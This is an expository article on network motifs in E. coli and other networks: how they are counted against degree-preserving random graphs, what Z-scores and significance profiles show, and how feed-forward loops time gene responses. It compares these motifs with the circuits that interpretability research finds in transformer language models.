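# Network motifs in gene regulation and recurring circuits in language models

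## Gene networks, language models and what it means for a circuit to recur

In systems biology, a network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs in a network significantly more often than in randomized versions of the same network. In 2002 Uri Alon's group reported that a few such patterns make up much of the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and proposed that each does a particular job in the cell. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside trained neural networks, have since made a similar proposal that the same small circuits form again and again in different models. In both cases, researchers infer what a pattern is for from how often it occurs. To judge either proposal, a reader needs to know what the networks are, what counts as a pattern in them, and what "again and again" means, since the phrase can mean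 at least three different things.

### Genes as a directed graph

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription, and then builds the protein from the RNA copy. Cells do not make all their proteins all the time. A bacterium, for example, has little use for the enzymes that digest a sugar when that sugar is absent. Much of the control happens during transcription. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA near the start of a gene and change how often the cell copies it. A factor that raises the rate is an activator, and one that lowers it is a repressor. Many factors change their behavior in response to a signal, typically a small molecule that attaches to the protein.

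Transcription factors are products of genes, so one factor can control the gene for another. Biologists draw these interactions as a directed graph called the transcription network. Each gene is a node, and an arrow from gene X to gene Y means that X's protein raises or lowers the production of Y's protein. In bacteria, several neighboring genes often share a single RNA copy. Such a group is called an operon, and one node can represent the whole group.

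Each arrow in the network represents an experimental result. Lara, Gama-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12*, describe an interaction as a triplet of the factor, its target, and a positive or negative effect. They maintain RegulonDB, a database of *E. coli* regulation, and require two kinds of evidence before adding an arrow. The factor must bind near the start of the gene, and its presence or absence must change the gene's activity. Binding alone is not enough because most binding sites found by genome-wide methods have no demonstrated effect. The database held 5,446 interactions in 2024, and the curators rated the evidence for 3,912 of them as strong or better. Alon's group had 577 interactions in 2002, but the two totals are not strictly comparable because the older one merges all the arrows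 from one factor to one operon. Any count of patterns in this network is therefore specific to one version of the database.

A subgraph is a set of nodes and the arrows between them. The most important one here is the feed-forward loop (FFL), which has three nodes and three arrows: X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z. X acts on Z both directly and through Y. No arrow runs back to X, so this is not a feedback loop. Each of the three arrows can activate or repress, which gives eight versions.

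*E. coli* has an FFL in the genes for using arabinose, a sugar it takes up only when glucose, its preferred food, is unavailable. According to *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, two transcription factors control these genes. CRP becomes an activator when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that signals the absence of glucose, and AraC becomes one when it binds arabinose. CRP promotes the production of AraC, and both promote *araBAD*, the operon for the enzymes that break arabinose down. This is an FFL with three activating arrows, in which CRP is X, AraC is Y and *araBAD* is Z.

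The drawing simplifies AraC's effect on *araBAD* to a single plus sign. *Negative auto-regulation increases the input dynamic-range of the arabinose system* explains that AraC both activates and represses *araBAD* by bending the DNA into a loop, and that it also represses its own gene, which the drawing omits. The graph also doesn't show how strong each effect is, how quickly each protein builds up, or whether Z needs both X and Y or only one of them. Two loops with identical drawings can differ in all of these respects.

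### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer contains attention heads that operate in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At the end, the model converts the vector at each position into scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary.

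The residual stream connects these parts. At each token position, it is a running total of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a shared channel that does no processing of its own. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 20 directly, without going through the layers between them. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often uses only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and not interact.

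An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i it computes a weight for each position up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. It then mixes the stream vectors x in those proportions and applies two matrices that training has fixed:

output at i = W_O W_V (A_i1 x_1 + A_i2 x_2 + … + A_ii x_i)

The weights A determine where the information comes from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head extracts and how it enters the stream at the new position. These are separate matters, and heads specialize in both. For example, one head might always copy from the previous token, whatever that token is. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had much less success in understanding MLP blocks and left them out of most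 of their analysis, which covered models of at most two layers. This is probably one reason early work on language-model circuits focuses so heavily on attention heads.

Heads and MLP blocks can serve as the nodes of a graph, just as genes can. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with between 234 such components (Google's Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Alibaba's Qwen3 4B). Because all outputs go into the shared stream, every component connects to every component downstream of it, which gives the 234-component model more than 26,000 connections. Biologists have to discover which genes regulate which, whereas a transformer's architecture fixes all the connections in advance and researchers have to decide which of them carry enough influence to count.

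A circuit is the subgraph that remains after that decision, made up of components and connections that, on the researcher's account, carry out a given behavior. Researchers also choose what counts as a node. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this approach on image-recognition networks, used features as nodes instead of whole components. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something recognizable, such as a curve. The resulting circuit also depends heavily on the selection method. Li and Subramani ran two automated circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models, and on average only 23 percent of the components picked by at least one method for a task were picked by both.

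### Testing what a component does

The simplest test is ablation, which means switching a component off or overwriting its output and seeing what the model loses. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. Both methods are imprecise. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component that matters for any of these will impair the model, but the impairment alone does not reveal which piece of information the component was needed for.

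Activation patching narrows this down by replacing activations from one prompt with activations from another. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching does not reveal components that work identically for both prompts, because the swap leaves their output unchanged. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching would instead locate components that carry information about the prompt's language. Every patching result is about the difference between two prompts, and it holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried.

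The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a component's activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, while copying them from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. The two tests can disagree. If a component C needs both A and B to produce the right answer, corrupting A spoils the answer, but restoring A in the altered run does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A in the original run has no effect because B still works, so the test for necessity misses A's role.

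Backup components exist in real language models. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should answer "Mary", and certain attention heads raise the score of that name. When researchers ablate those heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over much of their role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70 percent of the loss, so the measured drop is less than a third of what the ablated heads contributed.

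Biologists use much the same logic when they remove a transcription factor and observe its target. But that experiment establishes only a single arrow, and they need further work to find out whether the three arrows of a feed-forward loop (FFL) do anything together.

### Three senses of recurrence

Motif counts mainly measure how often a pattern recurs within one network. In *E. coli*, the FFL recurs many times with different genes in its three positions. *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compiled the known interactions and found 393 FFLs with CRP in the X position alone. One kind contains AraC and the arabinose genes; another contains the factor GadX and a gene for acid resistance. CRP controls 432 genes, 51 of which encode transcription factors, and wherever CRP and one of those factors share a target, the three form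 an FFL. The 393 loops are therefore hardly independent, since a regulator with that many targets will form many loops whether or not the loops are useful. When Yang and colleagues varied the level of cAMP, the target gene responded appreciably in only 202 of them.

A circuit can also recur across independently produced networks rather than within one, as when it appears in different species or in models from separate training runs. Interpretability researchers call this universality, after the 2020 claim by Olah and colleagues that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A universal circuit could appear exactly once in every model, in which case no count within a single model would pick it out. How much such a finding means depends on how independent the networks are. Bacterial species have common ancestors, and models often have the same architecture and much of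 the same training text. Two models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, are closer to retrained copies than to separate species.

The remaining possibility is that one network uses the same component for several behaviors. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found in GPT-2 Medium that the circuit for the John-and-Mary task shared 78 percent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. Li and Subramani tested how specific circuits are to their tasks, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They ablated each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. With whole heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one circuit-finding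 method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. With single neurons as the nodes, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Such components may be necessary for everything the model does, so overlap between circuits doesn't by itself show that tasks share an algorithm.

The argument for treating recurring patterns as functional units has four steps: a pattern recurs, it recurs more often than expected by chance, it therefore has a function, and other networks will therefore contain it too. The last two steps each need their own evidence. In biology, the meaning of "recurs" also changes during the argument, from repeating within one network to a prediction that the pattern will appear in other networks.

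## How a network motif is found

Alon's group developed a procedure to test whether a pattern recurs in a network more often than expected by chance. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) first used it on one bacterium, in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*. Later that year, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) extended it to yeast, a nervous system, food webs, electronic circuits and the World Wide Web, in *Network motifs*. A program counts every small pattern in the real network, counts the same patterns in many random networks, and selects those that are far more common in the real one. The rule for generating the random networks is called the null model, and most of the difficulty of the method is in choosing it.

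### Counting the patterns

Two nodes can have no arrow between them, an arrow in either direction, or arrows in both directions, which gives four options. Three nodes form three pairs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to wire them. If we exclude wirings that leave a node unattached and count those that differ only in the nodes' names as one, 13 patterns remain. Four nodes have 199 such patterns.

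The program starts from each arrow in turn and adds neighboring nodes until it has a connected set of three or four nodes, then records which pattern the set forms. The pattern includes every arrow within the set, so the program records a feed-forward loop (FFL) only as an FFL, and not also as one regulator with two targets.

For *E. coli*, Shen-Orr and colleagues took 390 interactions from RegulonDB and added 187 from the literature, giving 577 among 424 operons. In 58 of these, a transcription factor regulates its own operon. The motif search excluded those and used the remaining 519 arrows. The network has no cycles apart from self-regulation, which rules out the nine of the 13 three-node patterns that contain a cycle or a two-way arrow. Only the other four occur, as *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns* confirms: one regulator with two targets,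 two regulators with one target, a chain, and the FFL. The network contains 40 FFLs.

### Swapping the arrows

To make a random network, the program picks two arrows from the real one, say from CRP to *araBAD* and from another regulator, FNR, to the operon *cydAB*. It swaps their targets, so that CRP now points to *cydAB* and FNR to *araBAD*. If either new arrow already exists, the program tries another pair instead. After enough swaps the original pairings are gone, but every node still has as many incoming and outgoing arrows as before. CRP, for example, still has an unusually large number of targets, but they are now arbitrary. This method is called degree-preserving randomization, because a node's degree is its number of arrows.

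No general theorem gives the number of swaps needed. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, tracked the number of FFLs as they scrambled the *E. coli* network and saw it level off after about one attempted swap per arrow. They suggested 100 per arrow as more than enough, which comes to about 52,000 for *E. coli*. *Comparative analysis of graph randomization* (2024) still gives 100 as the proposed value.

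The 2002 papers also used a second algorithm, which was flawed. It cuts every arrow in half and joins the loose ends at random. To make every possible network equally likely, the program should discard the whole network whenever a join duplicates an existing arrow, but almost every attempt produces a duplicate when the network has highly connected nodes. The 2002 version drew a different pair of ends instead, which makes some networks more likely than others. Oliver King pointed out the problem, and Milo, Kashtan and colleagues demonstrated it on a toy network with 91 possible wirings, one of which the algorithm produced too rarely. The effect on the published results is small. For *E. coli*, the flawed method gives an average of 7.67 FFLs and swapping gives 7.63. The largest discrepancy among the real networks they checked was in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, where the averages were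 94.5 and 88.3.

### How many loops to expect

Keeping the degrees fixed has a large effect on the expected count, which a short calculation brings out. Suppose someone scatters 519 arrows among 424 nodes with no regard to degrees. The chance that a particular node points to another particular node is about 519/424². There are about 424³ ways to choose which nodes serve as X, Y and Z, and each choice is an FFL if three specific arrows all exist. The expected number of FFLs is therefore

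424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

With degrees fixed, the average number of loops in the 2002 table is 7, with a standard deviation of 3. The 40 observed loops are therefore between five and six times the expected number under this null model, compared with about 22 times under the one that doesn't fix degrees.

The difference comes from hubs, nodes with very many arrows. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues, in *Subgraphs in random networks*, derived an approximate formula for it. Let K be a node's number of outgoing arrows and R its number of incoming ones, with angle brackets for the average over all nodes. In a network without two-way arrows,

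expected FFLs ≈ ⟨K(K−1)⟩ × ⟨RK⟩ × ⟨R(R−1)⟩ / ⟨K⟩³

Each factor in the numerator corresponds to one position in the loop. X needs two outgoing arrows, Y needs one incoming and one outgoing, and Z needs two incoming. Because K(K−1) grows roughly with the square of K, concentrating outgoing arrows in a few regulators raises the expected count. One regulator with 50 targets contributes 50 × 49 = 2,450 to the first sum, while ten regulators that split the same 50 arrows evenly contribute 10 × 5 × 4 = 200. If the arrows fall evenly at random, the formula reduces to ⟨K⟩³, which is the 1.8 above. The same effect appears in yeast, where 1,052 arrows among 685 nodes would give about 3.6 FFLs without fixed degrees, while the degree-preserving networks had 11 on average.

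Fixing the degrees is the more demanding test, and the *E. coli* count passes it. Critics later asked whether a fair comparison should also fix other properties of the network.

### The Z-score and the cutoffs

The Z-score expresses the excess in units of the random variation:

Z = (real count − random mean) / random standard deviation

Milo, Kashtan and colleagues give more precise figures for the randomized networks, a mean of 7.63 feed-forward loops (FFLs) and a standard deviation of 3.05, which yield a Z-score of about 10.5 for the FFL in *E. coli*. If the randomized networks did not have fixed degrees, the standard deviation would be roughly the square root of 1.8, or 1.35, and Z would be about 28.

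The Z-score did not itself decide what counted as a motif. Milo and colleagues offered it as a "qualitative measure" and used three other criteria, which the supplement to their paper sets out:

- The probability P that a randomized network contains the pattern at least as often as the real one must be below 0.01. The group estimated P by generating 1,000 randomized networks and counting.
- The pattern must occur at least four times on completely separate sets of nodes.
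- The real count must exceed the random mean by more than 10 percent. In a large network the random counts can vary so little that a trivial difference would otherwise pass.

Converting a Z-score into a probability is risky because it assumes that the random counts follow a bell curve exactly. A Z of 10 would then be extremely unlikely, but 1,000 random networks are too few to establish the curve's shape that far out. They support only the claim that P is below about 0.001.

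Requiring separate nodes matters because FFLs overlap heavily. *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network* lists the loops in a slightly different version of the network. Seven of them consist of FNR, a second regulator called ArcA, and one of seven operons that both control, so all seven depend on the single arrow from FNR to ArcA. Another five share the regulators of the flagellum, the bacterium's propeller. According to *Aggregation of topological motifs in the Escherichia coli transcriptional regulatory network*, all but one of the 42 belong to just six clusters of connected loops. Shen-Orr and colleagues reported that their own 40 loops represent 40 target operons in 22 systems, with ten different regulators in the X position. The number of systems is more relevant than the number of loops as evidence that evolution arrived at the same design repeatedly,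 though even 22 may be too high.

The total count of feed-forward loops (FFLs) also combines coherent and incoherent ones. An FFL is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, and incoherent if the signs are opposite. Shen-Orr and colleagues found 34 coherent loops, compared with 4.4 ± 3 in randomized networks, but only 6 incoherent loops, compared with 2.5 ± 2 (P around 0.03). The incoherent loops alone would have missed the cutoff of 0.01, so the FFL is a motif in this dataset because of its coherent versions.

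Milo and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss patterns that matter to the organism but aren't statistically significant. Feedback between genes may be one example. Shen-Orr and colleagues found no transcriptional feedback loops in *E. coli* beyond self-regulation, but this was not unusual, because more than 80 percent of the randomized networks had none either. They also cited a virus that infects *E. coli* and whose genetic switch relies on such feedback. The method would also miss an important circuit that occurs only once in a network, because a motif must occur at least four separate times.

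### Patterns of four nodes

A four-node pattern might be common only because it contains an FFL. To control for this, Milo and colleagues compared four-node counts with those in random networks that matched the real one in degrees and in counts of all 13 three-node patterns. To build each random network, they started with a fully scrambled network and calculated a mismatch score E. For each of the 13 patterns, they divided the difference between the real and random counts by their sum, then added up the results. The program then tried further swaps, accepting any that lowered E and accepting those that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T). The "temperature" T started high, so that the search could escape local minima, and fell slowly until E reached zero.

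Of the 199 four-node patterns, only the bi-fan qualified as a motif in *E. coli*. In a bi-fan, two regulators each act on the same two targets. The network has 203 bi-fans, against 47 ± 12 in the randomized networks, a Z-score of 13. Shen-Orr and colleagues had earlier used randomized networks that matched only the degrees, which had 57 ± 14. The stricter null model lowered the expected count slightly, but the excess remained. In yeast, the bi-fan appeared 1,812 times, against 300 ± 40 in the randomized networks, and one other four-node pattern was significant.

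Shen-Orr and colleagues saw the bi-fan as a fragment of larger regions in which many regulators control many operons in overlapping combinations, rather than as a unit in its own right. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the network into six such regions, and noted that the boundaries would differ somewhat under other clustering rules. Their third motif was a single regulator that alone controls a whole group of operons. It is significant only above a certain size, because only large groups of this kind are rare in randomized networks. The FFL and the bi-fan have fixed definitions, which is probably partly why later work concentrated on them.

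### Later versions of the *E. coli* network

The group reported that its conclusions held when it removed or rearranged a quarter of the arrows at random, but errors in a database are not necessarily random. Salgado, Santos-Zavaleta and colleagues (2006), in *The comprehensive updated regulatory network of Escherichia coli K-12*, checked 346 interactions, counted gene by gene, that Alon's group had and RegulonDB had lacked. They found no published evidence for 19. Another 125 involved sigma factors, which are parts of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA and enable it to recognize where particular sets of genes begin. The curators moved these to a separate file because they did not consider them regulatory interactions. This is a systematic change that affects at least nine of the 42 listed FFLs, including the five for the flagellum, because each contains an arrow from a sigma factor.

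The number of known feed-forward loops (FFLs) has grown with the database. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, found 232. To see which loops account for the excess, they took each regulator in the Y position and divided its number of FFLs by the maximum possible, which is its number of regulators times its number of targets. The arabinose system scores 1 because CRP controls every operon that AraC does. Scores were high for regulators with one to four target operons and fell as the number of targets rose. Randomized networks with the same degrees did not have this decline. When Y was a hub, most of the overlap between its targets and X's was about what the null model predicts.

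The excess therefore persists in the larger network, but most of the 232 loops do not contribute to it. Only 74 of them have a Y with four or fewer targets. Camas and Poyatos concluded that only a small subset of each motif produces the statistical signal.

Researchers still use the procedure on variants of the FFL. *Circuits with broken fibration symmetries perform core logic computations in biological networks* applies it to a RegulonDB network of 879 nodes and 1,835 arrows, with a null model that also preserves the signs. It reports 12 feed-forward loops with added self-regulation, compared with 0.1 ± 0.2 in random networks. The Z-score is 49.4, nearly five times that of the original FFL, with fewer than a third as many occurrences. When a pattern is very rare in random networks, the standard deviation of its count is tiny, so a few occurrences are enough to produce a very large Z-score.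 *Complexity reduction by symmetry* applies the same procedure to structures in *E. coli* and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*.

### Worms, food webs, chips and the Web

Milo and colleagues treated all the other networks in the same way. The table shows some of their results. In a bi-parallel pattern, one node acts on two others, which both act on a fourth.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Pattern | Real | Randomized | Z |
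|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | FFL | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| | | | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | FFL | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| | | | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | FFL | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| | | | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| | | | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Little Rock Lake food web | 92 | 984 | Bi-parallel | 7,295 | 2,220 ± 210 | 25 |
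| Logic chip s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | FFL | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| Digital multiplier s838 | 512 | 819 | Three-node feedback loop | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |
| Web pages, one domain | 325,729 | 1.46 million | Three pages that all link to one another | 6.8 million | 50,000 ± 400 | 15,000 |

The feed-forward loop (FFL) qualifies as a motif in the worm's nervous system, but its count is only about 40 percent above the random mean, while in *E. coli* it is more than five times the random mean. In food webs, where arrows run from predator to prey, an FFL means that an animal eats both its prey and its prey's prey. This pattern is rarer than expected by chance. All seven food webs shared the bi-parallel pattern, and Milo and colleagues counted five as sharing a three-node chain. One of those five, Little Rock Lake, had 3,219 chains, compared with 3,120 ± 50 in the random networks. That excess of about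 3 percent is below the 10 percent minimum given in the supplement.

Milo and colleagues proposed that motifs reflect a network's function. Gene and neuron networks both carry information from sensors to the parts that act on it, and they share the FFL and the bi-fan, while food webs carry energy and have other motifs. Electronic circuits are the best test of this idea because engineers know what each one does. Five forward-logic chips shared the FFL, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern, while three digital fractional multipliers shared feedback loops instead. This is good evidence for the idea, although the multipliers look like one design at three sizes, with 122, 252 and 512 nodes and exactly 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops.

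The multipliers also show why Z-scores are hard to compare across networks of different sizes. Randomized versions of all three circuits have about one feedback loop, give or take one, so the Z-score roughly doubles each time the real count doubles, from 9 to 18 to 38. The largest circuit has more copies of the same pattern, but it isn't more strongly organized than the smallest. The Web's Z-score of 15,000 therefore can't be compared directly with the score of 10 for *E. coli*.

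### Significance profiles and superfamilies

The abstract of the October 2002 paper already suggests that motifs "may thus define universal classes of networks". Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, developed this into a method for comparing networks of different sizes. They computed the Z-scores of all 13 three-node patterns, including the ones rarer than chance, and divided each by the length of the whole list taken as a vector:

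SP_i = Z_i / √(Z_1² + Z_2² + … + Z_13²)

The result is the network's significance profile. Doubling every Z-score leaves it unchanged, so the profile reflects only how over- or under-represented each pattern is relative to the others. The group then correlated the profiles of different networks and called clusters of networks with similar profiles superfamilies.

The transcription networks of *E. coli*, *B. subtilis* and yeast (in two versions) formed the tightest superfamily, with correlations above 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Milo and colleagues noted in the same paper that the 13 values are not independent and have only seven degrees of freedom, and in networks like these they have fewer still. The number of pairs of arrows that leave the same node depends only on the degrees, so randomization cannot change it. If there are no two-way arrows,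 each pair is either inside an FFL or forms the open pattern of one regulator with two targets, so one more FFL means exactly one fewer open pattern. The same holds for pairs of arrows that enter the same node and, if there are no three-node cycles, for chains. All four counts then differ from their random means by the same amount, the FFL count in the opposite direction from the other three, and have the same standard deviation. If the Z-score of the FFL is z, the other three are −z, and the profile is 0.5 for the FFL and −0.5 for each of the others, however large z is.

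The *E. coli* network has no cycles, and the group deleted the one or two two-way arrows from the yeast networks before computing their profiles. Any such network with an excess of FFLs will have nearly this profile, so the correlation above 0.99 between the profiles adds little to the finding that each network has that excess.

The second superfamily is more informative because its networks contain two-way arrows, so they can differ in more ways. It consists of signaling between proteins in mammalian cells, the gene networks that guide development in fruit flies and sea urchins, and the neurons of *C. elegans*. Milo and colleagues attributed the split between the two biological superfamilies to speed. A bacterium must react to a nutrient or a stress within minutes, about as long as it takes to make one protein, so long chains of regulation would be too slow. Development takes hours, which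 leaves time for more steps. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the clusters, and some of the networks are small (the sea urchin's has 45 nodes and 83 arrows).

Networks of linked web pages and networks of friendships within groups of people formed a third superfamily, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between the two kinds. A fourth contained word networks, in which arrows run from each word to the words that directly follow it in a text. English, French, Spanish and Japanese had similar profiles, with few triangles. Milo and colleagues could reproduce the profile with a random graph that had 1,000 nodes in one group, 10 in another, and arrows only between the groups. Language roughly fits this structure because a word from one category, such as a preposition, tends to precede a word from a different category. Milo and colleagues also used models that link points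 to their near neighbors in space to match the four-node profiles of a power grid and of folded proteins.

Milo and colleagues offered two explanations for the superfamilies. Networks might share a profile because they evolved to do similar tasks, or different histories might have led to the same local structure by accident. They found the first explanation more intriguing, but their own models support the second in at least some cases, since a random graph with two groups of nodes performs no task and still has the profile of a language.

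## What a feed-forward loop does in a cell

In *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif* (2003), Shmoolik Mangan and Uri Alon used a mathematical model to study whether the three arrows of a feed-forward loop (FFL) do anything together, which counting loops cannot show. In the model, the loop affects timing: one common version delays the target gene's response to a signal, and another speeds it up. Alon's group then looked for these effects in living *E. coli* and found them in the genes for arabinose, flagella and galactose. This is the strongest evidence that a motif can be a functional unit, because the behavior follows from a model of the wiring and the group observed it in natural systems.

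### Eight types and two input rules

Activation (+) and repression (−) can combine in eight ways in the loop. Biologists label the four coherent combinations C1 to C4 and the four incoherent ones I1 to I4. The sign of the indirect path is the product of the signs of its two arrows. In C4, for example, X represses Y and Y represses Z, so more X means less Y and therefore more Z. X also activates Z directly, so the two paths agree.

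| Type | X on Y | X on Z | Y on Z | Share in *E. coli* | Share in yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | + | + | + | 37.7% | 46.4% |
| C2 | − | − | + | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| C3 | + | − | − | 10.5% | 0 |
| C4 | − | + | − | 8.0% | 0 |
| I1 | + | + | − | 28.0% | 37.4% |
| I2 | − | − | − | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| I3 | + | − | + | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| I4 | − | + | + | 4.4% | 0 |

The shares come from *Analysis of feedforward loops*, an online textbook chapter that took them from a published chart. The table corrects the chapter's plotting code, which swaps the two organisms' names. *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2006) gives the underlying counts of 138 FFLs in an updated *E. coli* network and 56 in yeast. It used operons as nodes. Another group had used single genes and reported several hundred new loops, but that method can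 create false ones. For example, if an operon contains genes for a transcription factor and an enzyme, and the factor regulates its own operon, any outside regulator of that operon appears to form an FFL with the two genes.

Some loops have no fixed type, because a regulator can activate a gene under some conditions and repress it under others, as AraC does with *araBAD*. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, which counts FFLs in 122 models of gene networks, puts loops with such an interaction in a separate category.

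The signs also don't determine how Z combines its two inputs. If X and Y are both activators, Z may need both of them (an AND rule) or either one (an OR rule). For a repressor, the rule applies to its absence, so an I1 loop with an AND rule makes Z when X is present and Y is not. Two possible rules for each of the eight types give 16 kinds of FFL. The rule depends on how the proteins bind near the start of the gene. For instance, if Z needs two activators but only one can bind at a time, the cell can never switch Z on.

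### A delay in one direction

Consider a C1 loop with an AND rule. A signal activates X at time zero, when the cell contains no Y. From then on the cell makes Y at a constant rate β and loses it in proportion to the amount present, partly because the protein breaks down and partly because growth dilutes it:

dY/dt = β − αY

Y approaches a steady level, Yst = β/α, at which production and loss balance:

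Y(t) = Yst (1 − e^(−αt))

Suppose Y has no effect on Z below some threshold K and its full effect above it. Z then has to wait until Y(t) = K. Solving for t gives the delay:

T_on = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

When the signal ends, X becomes inactive and the AND rule is no longer satisfied, so production of Z stops at once, however much Y remains. The Z protein already in the cell still takes time to disappear. This behavior is called sign-sensitive delay because production of Z responds with a delay when the signal appears but not when it ends.

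If Y is a stable protein in a cell that divides every 30 minutes, dilution alone would halve its concentration in each cycle, so α = ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023 per minute. If K is half of Yst, the delay is exactly 30 minutes. A 20-minute signal raises Y to only 37 percent of Yst, and the cell makes no Z. A 40-minute signal results in ten minutes of Z production. The loop therefore filters out isolated short pulses, although two pulses close together can trigger production. If a second 20-minute signal begins ten minutes after the first one ended, Y starts from 29 percent of Yst and crosses the threshold after about 15 minutes, which leaves five minutes for making Z.

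The delay is very sensitive to the threshold K. In the same cell, it is less than 5 minutes if K is 10 percent of Yst and about 100 minutes if K is 90 percent. If K is above Yst, Z never turns on. The wiring makes a delay possible, but the length of the delay depends on quantities that are not in the wiring diagram.

Real genes also respond more gradually than the threshold model assumes. A common way to write the AND rule, which *Analysis of feedforward loops* derives from the possible states of the DNA, is

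f(x, y) = x^n y^m / [(1 + x^n)(1 + y^m)]

Here x and y are the amounts of the two activators relative to their thresholds, and f is the production rate as a fraction of its maximum. Large exponents n and m give a sharp switch, as in the calculation above, and small ones give a slow rise, so the delay has no clear end.

### The arabinose and flagella genes

In the arabinose system, CRP, AraC and *araBAD* form a C1 loop with an AND rule. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested whether such a loop behaves as the model predicts in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003). They attached the gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP) to a copy of the promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls *araBAD*, so that the culture glowed more as the promoter became more active. The promoter responded late when CRP became active, and without delay when CRP became inactive.

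The result is impressive because the asymmetry appeared even though the natural system is more complicated than the model. For example, AraC represses its own gene, which generally makes a protein reach its steady level sooner and should therefore shorten the delay. The asymmetry may help the bacterium by keeping it from making arabinose enzymes every time its glucose supply dips briefly, but *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, a recent theoretical treatment, describes the biological importance of such delays as a hypothesis.

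With an OR rule, the delay moves to the other end of the signal. Z starts as soon as X is active. When X goes off, Y keeps Z going until it has decayed from Yst to K:

T_off = (1/α) ln(Yst/K)

With K at half of Yst and a 30-minute cell cycle, this delay is also 30 minutes. Here, however, a lower threshold lengthens the delay, because Y takes longer to fall below it. With K at 10 percent of Yst, production continues for about 100 minutes after the signal ends.

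The genes for the bacterium's flagella have this design. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* identifies X as the master regulator FlhDC, Y as a second activator, FliA, and Z as *fliL*, an operon with seven genes for the motor. *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (Kalir, Mangan and Alon, 2005) measured the activity of these genes at high time resolution. It calls the input rule a SUM because the contributions of the two activators add up, but either one is enough to keep the operon active, as with OR. The operon turned on without delay when FlhDC became active and stayed on for a while after FlhDC was gone. A cell can therefore keep building a flagellum through a brief loss of the signal.

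The arabinose and flagella loops have the same three plus signs but delay opposite steps. Predicting a C1 loop's behavior therefore requires knowing its input rule as well as its signs.

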